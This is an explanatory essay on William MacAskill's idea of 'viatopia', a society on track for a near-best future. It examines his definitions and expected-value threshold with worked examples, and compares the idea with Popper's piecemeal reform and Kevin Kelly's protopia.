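# Viatopia: aiming for a society on a good trajectory without fixing the destination

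## What viatopia means and how it is defined

Viatopia is the philosopher William MacAskill's name for an intermediate stage in which a society is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. MacAskill helped found the effective altruism movement and now works at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how the world might handle the arrival of AI far more capable than people. He says the name means "by way of this place". People in a viatopia may have little idea what their final destination should be, but they are well placed to reach an extremely good one. He compares them to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who have reason to climb to higher ground before they know where they should go.

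The proposal starts from the race among several of the world's largest companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains. MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, finds almost no account of what a good society would look like if one of them succeeded. Company leaders usually list benefits such as cures for diseases, better mental health, great prosperity and very good education, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described them at most length. MacAskill objects that such a list describes our own society with more money and better medicine, whereas superintelligence would transform how society works.

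MacAskill allows a few partial exceptions. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how life could have meaning once nobody needs to work. Eric Drexler argues, under the name "Paretopia", that AI-driven abundance would let everyone gain enormously by cooperating, so most people should care more about whether the abundance arrives than about enlarging their share of it. But MacAskill doesn't have a full picture of his own either. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that runs a podcast, he tried to imagine humans living alongside trillions of AI beings and said, "I have no clue what that good society looks like."

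MacAskill thinks we are morally uncertain, meaning that we do not know which moral view is correct or which one we would accept after ideal reflection. More thinking might help, but some decisions may have to be made first. A society that is wrong about ethics can correct itself later only if it has avoided locking in the mistake. Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs becomes very hard to change for a very long time, as it would if a constitution gave one family permanent absolute power. MacAskill therefore asks what condition society should be in while people are still working things out, rather than aiming straight at an ideal society (utopianism) or fixing one pressing problem at a time with no destination in view (protopianism).

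Tristan Katz, commenting on MacAskill's essay, objected that a "positive vision" is the wrong frame for a transition with such immense risks, and that the priority should be to delay it until people can make it safe. Talk of a good outcome might make the whole enterprise sound like a good idea, which seems a fair worry about how people will hear the word "viatopia". It is a weaker objection to the concept, because the definition doesn't require anyone to build superintelligence soon, or ever, and delay would bring viatopia closer if it improved society's prospects.

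### From being able to steer to being on track

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier promoted the long reflection, a proposed stable and safe period in which humanity works out what is valuable. A long reflection would be one kind of viatopia, and there may be others. MacAskill does not define viatopia as lasting a long time, because superintelligence could do a great deal of reflection in little calendar time.

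MacAskill (2025) described viatopia as a condition in which "society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they may be". The description appeared in *Better Futures*, part of a series of essays that Forethought published in August 2025 on improving the futures in which humanity survives. He thought it plausible that such a society would have very little existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of some other near-total loss of value), make room for many moral points of view, keep many futures open and make its major decisions through thoughtful, reflective processes. He did not discuss viatopia further in the series, but said he hoped to write more about it.

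He did so on 7 January 2026, with new wording that defined viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in April 2026, he kept "on track" and defined a near-best future as one at least 90% as good as a future that we could have.

The 2025 wording describes a society's ability to guide itself to a very good future, while the 2026 wording describes its prospect of reaching one. A society could have the ability without the prospect. With free debate, honest institutions and a wide choice of futures, its members could find out what is best and bring it about, but instead spend their resources on themselves or on projects they happen to like. This is plausible. When MacAskill told 80,000 Hours why he doubts that everyone will come to act on the best moral view, he named lack of motivation as the most likely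 reason, since people can accept the arguments for vegetarianism or for giving to charity and still change nothing. Under the 2025 wording, this society is a viatopia because it can guide itself. Under the 2026 wording it is not, unless something other than its members' good intentions leads it to a very good future anyway.

A society can also be on track without being able to steer. Suppose a near-best future is easy to reach, so that almost any rich and peaceful society gets there. MacAskill thinks this is probably false, and he concedes that if it were true, viatopia would not be a very interesting idea, because we would most likely reach it regardless. Or suppose a single ruler holds the correct values and has locked them in. That society would have excellent prospects, but its people would not guide its course. MacAskill expects any single actor to have the wrong moral outlook, even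 after reflection, so on his view this case should almost never arise, but the later wording of the definition still counts it as viatopia.

The essay does not say how big a change this was. The post that launched the series, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, already has the phrase "on track to a truly wonderful future", some way before the definition in terms of self-guidance. The January essay ends with a society that has the resources, wisdom and flexibility to steer itself. I think both ideas were there from the beginning, and that MacAskill has made the good outcome part of the definition and kept steering as the main way to reach it. Under the newer wording, someone defending a proposal can no longer just show that an institution would let people reflect and choose well, because it also has to be likely that they will.

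### The definition in the January 2026 footnote

MacAskill defines "on track" more precisely in the essay's second footnote. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a ticket with a one-in-four chance of winning £200 has an expected value of £50.

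A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. This means there is only a one in 10,000 chance of a better future. Such an outcome is far better than anyone should expect, but it could still happen, so the benchmark is not an unattainable ideal.

MacAskill uses "outcome" to mean the whole history of a society, including how it gets wherever it ends up, so that the definition accommodates people who care about process. For example, someone may believe that if a dictator seizes power and then carries out a benevolent plan, the result cannot be near-best, however pleasant the later centuries are. That person can rate the entire outcome lower because the seizure is part of the history. The 2025 series set aside the question of whether a great future requires a just or legitimate process. The 2026 definition also leaves this open, so the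 answer depends on the moral view being applied.

Judging whole histories also means that a viatopia need not be an especially nice place to live, because in a very long future the time spent there contributes only a small part of the total value. Conversely, a society can be wonderful to live in without being a viatopia. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion wonderfully happy people at any time, freedom, hardly any suffering, and an Earth restored to natural paradise. They argue that it could still fall far short of the best feasible future, for instance because it is small in scale or because its members have made an unseen moral mistake. If such a society had locked itself in at, say, a tenth of the achievable value, it would not be a viatopia.

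Half of a value makes sense only on a scale with a zero, which the January footnote does not give. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) sets the total extinction of Earth-originating life at 0 and a best feasible future at 1, with outcomes worse than extinction below zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define the values in between. A future is exactly half as good as a best feasible future if having it for certain is neither better nor worse than a coin toss between a best feasible future and near-term extinction.

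A society therefore just qualifies as a viatopia when its prospects are as good as a 50-50 gamble between a best feasible outcome and extinction. This definition ranks states of society by how good their prospects are, and doesn't give anyone permission to take such a gamble. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish hoping for a gamble from choosing it, since someone may think a gamble is the more valuable prospect and still think it very wrong to take large risks on other people's behalf.

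By MacAskill's estimates, our society is far below the threshold of 50 out of 100. He breaks the expected value of the future into Surviving (the probability of avoiding a near-zero-value future this century) and Flourishing (the expected value of the future if we avoid one), and multiplying the two gives a rough score. He puts Surviving above 80% and Flourishing below 10%. If we use 80% and 10%, the world today scores about 8. Eliminating all risk of catastrophe would raise the score only to 10 if Flourishing stayed at 10%. If Surviving stayed at 80%, Flourishing would have to rise to 62.5% for the score to reach 50.

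### Working through some cases

The table sets a best feasible outcome at 100 and extinction at 0. The cases are illustrations, not estimates about the real world. The last column applies a different test, which MacAskill offers for moral views that do not quantify value. Under this test, a near-best outcome must be very likely and an astronomically bad one very unlikely.

| Prospects of the society | Expected value | At least 50? | Near-best very likely, terrible very unlikely? |
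|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of 90, otherwise 0 | 54 | Yes | No |
| 45 for certain | 45 | No | No |
| 75% chance of 100, 25% chance of −100 | 50 | Yes, exactly | No |
| 60 for certain | 60 | Yes | No |
| 55% chance of 90, otherwise 0 | 49.5 | No | No |
| 95% chance of 95, otherwise 0 | 90.25 | Yes | Yes |

The society with 60 for certain passes comfortably, yet it will never reach a near-best future, which Moorhouse and MacAskill (who also call it a "eutopia") define as one with at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future. Meanwhile, a society that is more likely than not to reach 90 fails by half a point. So the short definition, "on track for a near-best future", and the precise one pick out different societies. The 50% figure matches a lower bar in *No Easy Eutopia*, that of a "mostly-great" future, which has at least half the value of a best feasible one. Treating 90 as the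 destination and 50 as how sure we need to be of reaching it reconciles the two definitions when the only alternative is worth nothing (the chance of reaching 90 then has to be about 56%), but not when a middling future is guaranteed.

The society with a 75% chance of 100 and a 25% chance of −100 has an expected value of exactly 50 (75 minus 25), so it qualifies. But the −100 outcome is a future as bad as the best feasible future is good, which presumably means suffering or oppression on an enormous scale for a very long time. The society therefore fails the test in the last column, and I don't think it comes close to passing, because 25% is not a "very low probability" in any ordinary sense.

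Expected value can account for horrors like these if the scale gives them enough weight. In *Better Futures* MacAskill mentions a draft estimate that, under moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering should count for perhaps four to ten times as much as goods such as happiness. Suppose that the bad future contains as much suffering as the best feasible future contains happiness. At equal weights the bad future scores −100. At a weight of four it scores −400, and the society's expected value falls from 50 to −25. If these two futures are the only possibilities, a society's expected value reaches 50 only if the chance of the bad one is at most 25% at equal weights, 10% at a weight of four, and about 4.5% at a weight of ten. The society in the table therefore qualifies only if its worst case scores no lower than −100. Two people who agree on every fact and probability could still disagree about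 whether it is a viatopia because they weigh suffering differently.

### Moral views that do not fit the formula

MacAskill wants people with many different moral outlooks to be able to use the concept, and he accepts that some of them will have to depart from the formula. The numbers come from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that if someone can rank every pair of risky prospects, and the ranking obeys certain consistency conditions, then amounts of value can represent that ranking. But some reasonable people will not rank every pair. They may hold that a future of contemplative monasteries and a future of bustling star systems are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, so "half as good" has no meaning for them.

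The test in the table's last column is for people who reject the idea that value comes in amounts. MacAskill presents it as a minor adaptation, but it is much stricter than the formula it replaces. A 60% chance of a near-best future meets the formula but is hardly a "very high" probability. The test also has no figures for "very high" and "very low". "Near-best" needs a new definition too, since 90% of the value of a best feasible future is itself an amount. It would have to mean something like "high enough in the ranking that little ranks above it".

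Other people reject impartial value altogether. They think the world can't be good or bad from nobody's point of view, and that there are only reasons for particular people to do particular things. For them, MacAskill suggests comparing states of society by their expected choiceworthiness, which is roughly how much reason there is to choose each one. He gives the suggestion only one sentence, and it would need more work before anyone could use it, because these reasons can vary with the chooser. If I have special reason to favour my own children or community, a state of society might count as a viatopia for me but not for you. It is not clear whether MacAskill would accept that or would want a single verdict we could both share.

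The simplest precaution for someone applying the target is to estimate a proposal's expected value and, separately, its probability of an astronomically bad outcome, so that a large upside cannot offset that risk. A proposal that does well on both measures is reasonably well supported whichever kind of moral view turns out to be right.

### Whose credences, and whose values

The probabilities in the definition are the credences, or degrees of belief, of a highly intelligent and well-informed observer. This is also a change from 2025, when Moorhouse and MacAskill located a best feasible future in "our distribution" of how well things could go. Forethought's supplement to the series uses "your probability distribution".

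If the credences are each person's own, what counts as a best feasible outcome can vary greatly from person to person. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that flourishing on the scale of a galaxy might be worth billions of times as much as a future that never leaves the solar system. Suppose Ada puts the chance of a flourishing galaxy at 1 in 1,000 and Ben puts it at 1 in 100,000. With the benchmark at 1 in 10,000, Ada's best feasible outcome includes the galaxy, while Ben's is at most a flourishing solar system. A society that never leaves the solar system might then count as a viatopia by Ben's standard and score almost nothing by Ada's. Pessimism about what is possible makes the target easier to hit, which is surely a defect.

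An ideal observer removes that problem, because Ada and Ben are then both trying to estimate what someone better informed would believe. But the observer can't know everything. An observer who knew exactly how history would go would put all the probability on one future, so the 99.99th percentile would be that same future, and every society with a future better than extinction would score 100%. The definition works only if the observer is much wiser than we are but still quite unsure what will happen, and MacAskill doesn't specify how much the observer should know within that range.

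In the phrase "judged from today", "today" should be a fixed date, so that lost opportunities continue to count as losses. I think MacAskill intends this. If the date moved forward with the calendar, a mediocre regime that took over the world and locked itself in could become a viatopia by destroying everything better than itself. Judged from the day after the takeover, even the best remaining future would be mediocre, and the regime might deliver more than half of its value.

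Besides credences about how likely each future is, the definition needs a notion of how good each one is, and MacAskill means this notion to be neutral about the nature of morality. A moral realist, who believes in objective facts about value, can read "value" as value according to the correct moral view. An anti-realist can read it as the preferences that he or she would have after some ideal process of reflection. On the anti-realist reading, two people whose ideally reflective preferences differ may classify the same society differently without either being mistaken, so whether a society is a viatopia can depend on whose preferences are used.

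No one can check a real society directly against the definition. The threshold is half the value of the best feasible future, and MacAskill says that we should act as though we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like. Any judgement therefore has to rely on indirect signs. Rob Wiblin raised a related point in an interview for 80,000 Hours, asking whether it is vacuous to say that, to reach a very good future, we should first get into a position from which we are likely to reach it. MacAskill granted that the idea is not very substantive by itself and called it a "framework concept", meant for organising thought. He would rather focus on the questions it raises, such as how widely people should share power and when the largest decisions should happen. That description seems right to me, since the definition fixes what counts as success but leaves open how we would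 recognise it.

### What a single threshold leaves out

A society that scores 54 passes the threshold and one that scores 49.5 fails, though the difference between them may be too small for anyone to estimate. Moorhouse and MacAskill say there is "nothing magical" about the 50% line for mostly-great futures, because on their definition of value, going from 10 to 20 is worth exactly as much as going from 45 to 55. Someone who cared only about crossing the line would prefer a reform that took society from 49 to 51 over one that took it from 8 to 30, and would give up 20 points of value by MacAskill's own measure. Policies are therefore better compared by how much they change expected value, with the threshold kept for describing the kind of society we want.

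The definition also gives odd results at the top of the scale. The benchmark of 100 is set at the 99.99th percentile, so some outcomes score above 100. On a moral view with no upper limit on value, a society with a 1% chance of an outcome worth 5,000 and a 99% chance of one worth nothing has an expected value of 50. It meets the definition, though nobody would describe it as on track. Judged from today, the chance of reaching such a society could be no more than 1%, because a greater chance would raise the benchmark.

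Whether a society counts as a viatopia also depends on where zero is set. Forethought measures value by the difference that Earth-originating life makes to the universe, and considers the case where aliens would otherwise have used some of the same resources for something worthwhile. The value we displace is then subtracted from ours. Suppose a society has an expected value of 50 and, without us, aliens would have used 40% of the resources in question. Forethought makes the simplifying assumptions that value is proportional to resources, that the two civilisations split resources evenly where they meet, and that both use them equally well. On these assumptions, displacement lowers the value of both the society and a best feasible future by 10 points. The society now has 40 out of a possible 90, or about 44%, so it is no longer a viatopia, even though nothing about the society itself has changed.

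A percentage also does not measure how good a future is in absolute terms. One contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value as barren or hollow. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might be such a future, and its joy, freedom and discovery would be real. A future worth 5 out of 100 could be better than anything people have ever lived through, even though most of the possible value would be missing.

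## Choosing between an ideal end-state, piecemeal repair and a waystation

Anyone setting long-run goals for a society must first decide what kind of goal to set. In the version of the wilderness story that MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, the lost adventurers have three options. They can guess which path leads to their destination and follow it, as a utopian would. They can deal with their most pressing problems, such as low supplies, as a protopian would. Or they can climb to higher ground first, as someone aiming for viatopia would. MacAskill prefers the third option, but his January essay covers the other two approaches in only three paragraphs, and both have better arguments than that suggests.

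### What an ideal offers, and what utopias have cost

The philosopher of science Karl Popper, the best-known opponent of the utopian case, gave one of its clearest statements in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (Popper, 1945). In his account, an action is rational only so far as it serves an aim. Many aims are steps towards other aims, and people who don't know where the steps should lead can't tell whether the steps help. A reformer should therefore work out the ideal state, at least in outline, before taking any practical action. Popper found this reasoning attractive and thought its appeal made it more dangerous.

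An ideal can also move people to act. Jonas Hallgren, commenting on MacAskill's essay, said that offering people something specific to do usually persuades them more than telling them what not to do, because a picture of the goal makes it easier to see which actions lead there. And an ideal gives people a standard for criticising arrangements that few people complain about. Suppose a society has never let women vote, and few people have thought to object. A reformer who looks for urgent complaints would overlook this, but someone with a picture of an equal society would notice it. *Principles and Policies* (2016), an article on Popper's method, argues that piecemeal reform suits the search for workable policies in an imperfect society but doesn't necessarily remove the need for guiding principles.

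MacAskill says, though, that people in every generation have felt sure they knew what a perfect society would look like, and that their descendants found the mistakes obvious. His earliest example is Plato's *Republic*. Popper quotes a passage from it in which philosophers take over a city and send everyone above the age of ten into the country, so that the philosophers can bring up the children free of their parents' habits. MacAskill expects our own utopias to look just as bad to people who know better.

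That argument assumes that later generations judge better than earlier ones. If moral opinion changes without improving, our horror at Plato's city doesn't show that Plato was wrong. Popper's version doesn't need this assumption. Rebuilding a whole society will probably take longer than the planners' lifetimes, and in that time people's ideals will change, for better or worse. The steps already taken may then lead away from the new ideal. If the reformers change course, they run the same risk again, and after many sacrifices they may be no closer to any ideal.

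The planners can avoid this only by stopping people from changing their minds, which is one of Popper's routes from utopianism to violence. In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 lecture, Popper adds that there is no scientific way to choose between two ultimate ends. People with rival ideals can't always settle the matter by argument, so each utopian has to win the others over or crush them. Rebuilding a society also causes many people great inconvenience for years, and the planners have to ignore their complaints. In suppressing the unreasonable complaints, they also suppress the reasonable ones, and can then no longer find out whether the plan is working.

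Soviet history fits this account closely. *Karl Popper*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of collectivised farming. Output fell steeply and some 10 million people died, partly in a famine that nobody intended and partly because the leaders murdered peasants who would not go along. Central planning also failed in less deadly ways. Alexander (2024), in *The Open Society as an Enemy*, explains that if the plan called for 1,000 coffins in an area and only 800 people died, workers still had to make the other 200. Officials judged success by the amount of raw material used, so chandeliers were made so heavy that ceilings were at risk. Popper had argued that nobody could know enough to plan a whole society, because nobody had enough experience of trying. Alexander points out that this leaves open what people might learn if they did try, and he uses these cases to fill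 the gap, since the Soviet Union tried for decades and did not learn how to do it.

All this is strong evidence against giving a few people the power to rebuild a society to a fixed plan. It is weaker evidence against utopianism in general, partly because people tend to label policies utopian after the event. Popper described the early Soviet policy of "war communism" as wiping the canvas clean, but he counted Lenin's New Economic Policy, which brought back money and markets, as a kind of piecemeal engineering. If failures count as utopian and recoveries as piecemeal, the piecemeal approach will always look better. The record also doesn't count against merely having an ideal. Popper accepted that people have realised ideals which others once declared impossible, such as institutions that keep the peace within a state.

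### Repairing one thing at a time

Popper's piecemeal engineer looks for and fights the greatest and most urgent evils in society, rather than seeking its greatest ultimate good. He may have an ideal society in mind, but he acts on plans for single institutions, such as unemployment insurance or an arbitration court. If one goes wrong, the damage is limited and he can correct it. Changing one institution at a time also lets him see which change had which effect. Popper says mechanical engineers can design an entire factory on paper only because a long series of small improvements to earlier machines taught them how.

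He also thinks people will agree more easily on such a programme. Those who suffer from poverty or war can say so, and the rest can hardly claim they would like to change places. An ideal society exists only in the imagination, so people have much less to examine together. His moral argument is that every generation has an equal claim to consideration, and nobody may sacrifice one generation for the happiness of a later one.

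The piecemeal engineer can still be ambitious, but each step has to stay small so that people can learn from it. Popper recommended a minimum income for everybody and saw no reason why an international police force should not work. Popper (1940), in *Ideal and reality in society*, also declined to fully defend the political "realist", whom opponents describe as an opportunist taking the line of least resistance.

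The futurist Kevin Kelly reached a similar view by studying technology. In *Protopia*, a post on his blog The Technium, he says he has not met a utopia he would even want to live in. He coined "protopia" in 2011 for a future that is slightly better than the present. Kelly suggests an improvement of 1% or 2% a year. If such a thing could be measured, compounding would make a society 2.7 times as good after a century at 1%, and more than seven times as good at 2%. He expects new problems to keep appearing, as ships bring shipwrecks and cheap food brings obesity, but he thinks each round of problems and solutions leaves people with a few more choices than before. Three hundred years ago, most people could be farmers or farmers' wives and not much else.

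Kelly's version of protopia is closer to viatopia than MacAskill's summary suggests. MacAskill says protopians avoid any big-picture view of where society should go, but Kelly describes protopia as a direction. He tells people to increase options at every turn, and he wants asteroid tracking and nuclear monitoring because progress compounds only if no catastrophe interrupts it. MacAskill lists both open options and a low risk of catastrophe among the things a viatopia might include. A reader called Simon reasonably asked him where the two approaches would recommend different actions.

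### A landscape with two peaks

In principle, piecemeal repair, or protopianism, can fail to reach a much better society when the way there leads through a worse one. MacAskill compares it to "hill climbing", a method in which a computer program searches for the best solution by making small changes and keeping those that help. Suppose four places in a row have heights of 3, 5, 1 and 10, where height stands for how good society is. A reformer who starts at 3 and takes only steps that improve matters will stop at 5, because every step from there leads down. Reaching the peak of 10, two places away, would mean dropping to 1 first.

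Alexander develops this into an objection to Popper. He borrows the picture from the biologist Sewall Wright, who in 1932 imagined the possible genotypes of a species as a landscape with fitness as height. Real policies interact, so a change that helps in one area may do harm in another, and a reformer who insists on steady improvement will usually end up on a minor peak. Alexander recommends tackling intertwined problems together and accepting that things may get worse for a while. His examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after the Second World War. Both governments had a vision of the society they wanted without a plan for every detail.

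A utopian standing on the peak of height 5 would set off straight away for the peak of height 10, but would end up stuck in the valley at height 1 if the map is wrong and the far peak doesn't exist. Someone who follows the waystation strategy first checks whether the far peak exists, and crosses only if it does. Suppose that checking always gives the right answer but loses the traveller 1 unit of height. The table shows the average result of each policy.

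| Chance that the far peak exists | Stay at 5 | Cross at once | Find out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 5 | 9.1 | 8.5 |

Finding out first is the best policy when the chance is between 20% and 75%. Below that range the traveller should stay put, and above it the utopian is right to go. The case for a waystation therefore applies to people who are quite unsure about the destination, as MacAskill believes we are. But if finding out lowers the payoff by more than about 2.2 units, it is never the best of the three policies, however uncertain the traveller is. Searching may also gain people very little if thoughtful people go on disagreeing about what they have found.

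The picture makes the long crossing look better than it should, because an average doesn't show who has to live in the valley. Popper would object that the people at height 1 may not be the ones who enjoy the 10. The picture also makes piecemeal reform look worse than it should, because it leaves out how the landscape changes. If each invention creates new problems and new options, as Kelly says, a peak may not stay a peak for long, and a society that keeps taking small steps may not get stuck. Lock-in is the important exception, because a society locked in at 5 can't take a path that opens later.

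### Ranking large problems that arrive together

MacAskill's main complaint about protopianism is that it can't set priorities. He expects the transition to superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once. People might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure disease and create abundance, and slowing down to invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. Telling them to solve the most urgent problem doesn't help if they don't know which one that is. Rob Wiblin, interviewing MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, replied that if AI might kill everyone soon, that is a near-term problem too. MacAskill answered that such a risk is harder to evaluate than death or poverty, and that protopianism offers no way to judge that one of them matters much more than another.

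This goes too far as a claim about Popper, who did have a rule for setting priorities. Under his "negative utilitarianism", politics should reduce suffering before it tries to increase happiness. But Popper trusted people to agree about evils because evils are "with us here and now", and a permanent dictatorship that might begin in ten years has not yet made anyone suffer. A very good future that never happens has no victims at all. Popper's rule can count a future catastrophe as future suffering, but he also held that our immediate duties are to the present generation and the next. A piecemeal engineer can therefore rank problems, but will tend to rank the loss of long-run possibilities low. MacAskill partly concedes this when he adds that protopianism, if it gives any guidance at all, might encourage people to grab short-term wins.

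Popper's method has a deeper problem in such a period. Trial and error works when errors are small, when people can trace them to a cause and when there is time to correct them. If many institutions change together, nobody can tell which change caused which effect, and people can't correct a permanent mistake even if they learn what caused it. These conditions are hard to meet even in ordinary times. Popper asked reformers to avoid changes so complex that they could not disentangle causes and effects, but a writer for Econlib calls it a heroic assumption that they can. The same doubt applies to viatopia, whose builders would have to predict the effects of large changes during an exceptionally confusing period.

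### The teenager and the lost travellers

MacAskill compares society to the lost travellers and to a teenager who does not know what to do in life but can still see that a good education will keep options open. Neither analogy fully fits a whole society.

The teenager's choice is easy because millions of people have already been to school and anyone can look at how their lives went, whereas no society has been through the arrival of superintelligence. Education also changes what students want. Someone who goes to university to become a lawyer may leave wanting to paint, so choosing a school is partly choosing a destination. A society's arrangements for teaching and debate will also shape its members' values, so a waystation can't be entirely neutral about which future they choose.

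High ground helps the travellers in MacAskill's analogy because their village stays put while they climb and they will recognise it from the top. People may disagree, however, about whether a possible future is the one they want. And if climbing means gaining wealth and technology, it changes the terrain too, since the same technology can produce new weapons. The travellers also all want to get home alive, whereas a society contains groups with different destinations, and whichever group reaches the top first may be able to stop the others. Lastly, climbing takes time. If one traveller is bleeding, the others should bandage the wound before they set off, so even in this analogy some piecemeal repair has to come first.

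### Is viatopia any easier to describe?

David Mathers raised the most direct objection in a comment on MacAskill's essay. He asked why we should be any better at describing viatopia than at describing utopia. If we are equally bad at both, he said, switching from one to the other is useless or harmful.

The best reply is that people often agree about means when they disagree about ends. MacAskill adapts the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A whole society might likewise want knowledge, wealth and the ability to avoid war, whatever future its members hope for. People can also agree on procedures. Wiblin compared this to people founding a country who can't yet agree on its laws but can agree to hold a constitutional convention. MacAskill liked the comparison, and recalled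 that about 40 people at the American convention debated for three months and settled on procedures that later generations could amend. Jordan Arel, in *Why viatopia is important*, also names tractability as a key advantage of the concept.

A description of viatopia doesn't have to be right in every detail, because a society that can notice and correct its mistakes can also correct its idea of viatopia, whereas a society that makes the wrong utopia permanent can't go back and fix it. People can also tell sooner whether a waystation is working. They can observe within years whether countries still settle disputes without war, but not whether a distant future will be near-best.

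The reply succeeds only if people still agree once the details are specified. Nearly everyone wants a very low risk of catastrophe, but they will disagree about how much surveillance to accept to get it, because their answers depend on what they think life is for. The shared goods must also be good when people with mistaken aims have them. It is not obvious that they are, because wealth and technology help a society reach a bad goal as well as a good one. People can also agree about what produces peace or wisdom and still be wrong, since that is a factual question.

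MacAskill's own list gives some support to Mathers, who noticed that the January essay did not mention the concentration of power or wealth. In the 80,000 Hours interview a few months later, MacAskill put the distribution of power first among the questions that an account of viatopia has to answer, and said he strongly favours spreading it widely. He also said that many people who worry about existential risk favour concentrating it, because a few powerful actors might be better able to stop anyone from building a catastrophic weapon. So the first sketch left out one of the most important features of the waystation, and people who share the goal of a safe passage disagree about what that feature should look like. The omission is not a serious fault, since MacAskill had called the list provisional.

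Mathers's objection is strongest against the conditions for reflection. MacAskill wants collective deliberation in which better arguments win out over time. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, that most lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that AI seems likely to make matters worse, or at least not sufficiently better. He thinks the solution may require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical reasoning works, that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. The objection is much weaker against plainer goods, such as peace and scientific knowledge, because people have long experience of lacking them. But protopians want those goods too, so the part of viatopia that is easiest to describe does not distinguish it from protopia.

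### Whether a Popperian could accept it

Viatopia's definition refers to a near-best future, so viatopia may look like an ideal end-state under another name. In *Optimization and its Discontents*, the Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists, makes a related objection to saturationism, MacAskill's theory that extra lives add less value once enough similar ones exist. The institute rejects the assumption that a theorist can derive the best future. It cites Popper's remark that we can't anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow, and says people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways and arguing about the results.

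Viatopia doesn't depend on saturationism, and its definition doesn't describe the best future. "Near-best" is a measure of success, and people can use it without a plan, as a doctor can try to improve a patient's health without picturing a perfectly healthy body. Viatopia doesn't require a final state either. One commenter asked MacAskill whether society should be a viatopia "all the way down", always open to revising its idea of the good. Because the definition applies "near-best" to whole histories, a future that never settles could count.

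A fixed end-state can still return when someone judges whether a society is on track, because they have to estimate how good its likely futures are using present-day values. An assessor who is sure that the best future consists of vast numbers of blissful digital minds will approve of whatever leads there, and is in practice a utopian. One safeguard is to ask whether a proposal still looks good to assessors with very different ideals. If it does, much of Popper's argument about violence no longer applies, because people can support the same waystation without first suppressing each other's visions.

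A follower of Popper could accept much of the programme. Popper valued democracy chiefly because it lets people remove bad rulers without bloodshed, so he would have welcomed institutions for finding and correcting errors. He also wanted to prevent international aggression, and he allowed the piecemeal engineer to hope for an ideal society. Charbel Raphael has suggested a mixture in which local communities experiment with positive visions, a "protopia budget" pays for solving the most pressing problems one by one, and viatopia serves as a shared culture that motivates people without dictating the destination. Most of this is compatible with Popper, provided that each reform is limited, reversible and of some benefit to people now alive.

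Popper and MacAskill would disagree about reforms that do not benefit living people. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that avoiding lock-in to a really bad future matters more than getting the near-term benefits of AI as quickly as possible. Popper could accept a delay that protects living people and their children from disaster, but not one that leaves the sick without a cure so that the far future can be richer. He held that nobody should balance one person's misery against another's happiness, and MacAskill's expected-value definition permits that. They would also disagree about permanence. MacAskill wants viatopian structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Popper would have wanted people to be able to repeal those structures too, because he thought the whole secret of scientific method was a readiness to learn from mistakes.

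## Working out how a society could reach a near-best future

Viatopia matters as a target only if a near-best future is unlikely to come by default, as MacAskill believes it is. He considers three ways a society could still reach one. So many futures may be near-best that people reach one without trying, most people may come to aim for one, or a few people may aim for one and make deals with everyone else.

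### How much is left to gain after survival

MacAskill roughly estimates Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, which gives the future a score of 8 out of 100. Removing every risk to survival would add only 2 points. MacAskill points out that raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would add the same amount, because 0.8 × 0.125 = 1 × 0.10. If every surviving society reached a best feasible future, the score would rise by 72 points, 36 times the gain from ending all risk to survival.

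The ratio depends heavily on the inputs. In Forethought's calculations, it is only 1.9 if Surviving is 65% and Flourishing is 50%, but 361 at 95% and 5%, and 9,801 at 99% and 1%. Most published estimates of survival are towards the high end of this range, so most of the disagreement is about Flourishing. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* cites a 4% risk of extinction from the forecasting site Metaculus, 1% from a survey of expert forecasters, and Toby Ord's 16% for existential risk of every kind this century.

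Multiplying the two numbers also ignores a connection between them. Suppose, as Forethought does, that our world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of existential catastrophe and a Flourishing of 19%, while a badly run world has a 38% risk and a Flourishing of 1%. The averages are still 20% and 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, the odds are 19 to 1 that the world is badly run, so the future they save is worth, on average, only 1.9% of a best feasible one. Preventing the catastrophe therefore does about a fifth of the good that the simple multiplication suggests.

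These figures measure the size of the two problems, not how much a year of work on either would achieve. Forethought thinks that if the case for working on Flourishing fails, it is probably because the work would achieve too little. A single company can invest in making its AI systems safe, and a single country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic. But rules about the rights of digital beings or the ownership of other solar systems need legislation, often in many countries, and few people are asking for it.

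### Whether people could hit the target without trying

Someone with an easygoing liberal outlook might say that the great evils of our world are poverty, violence, disease and oppression, and that once these are gone and people are rich and free to live as they like, most of what matters is in place. On this view, the common-sense utopia described earlier would be close to the best we could do.

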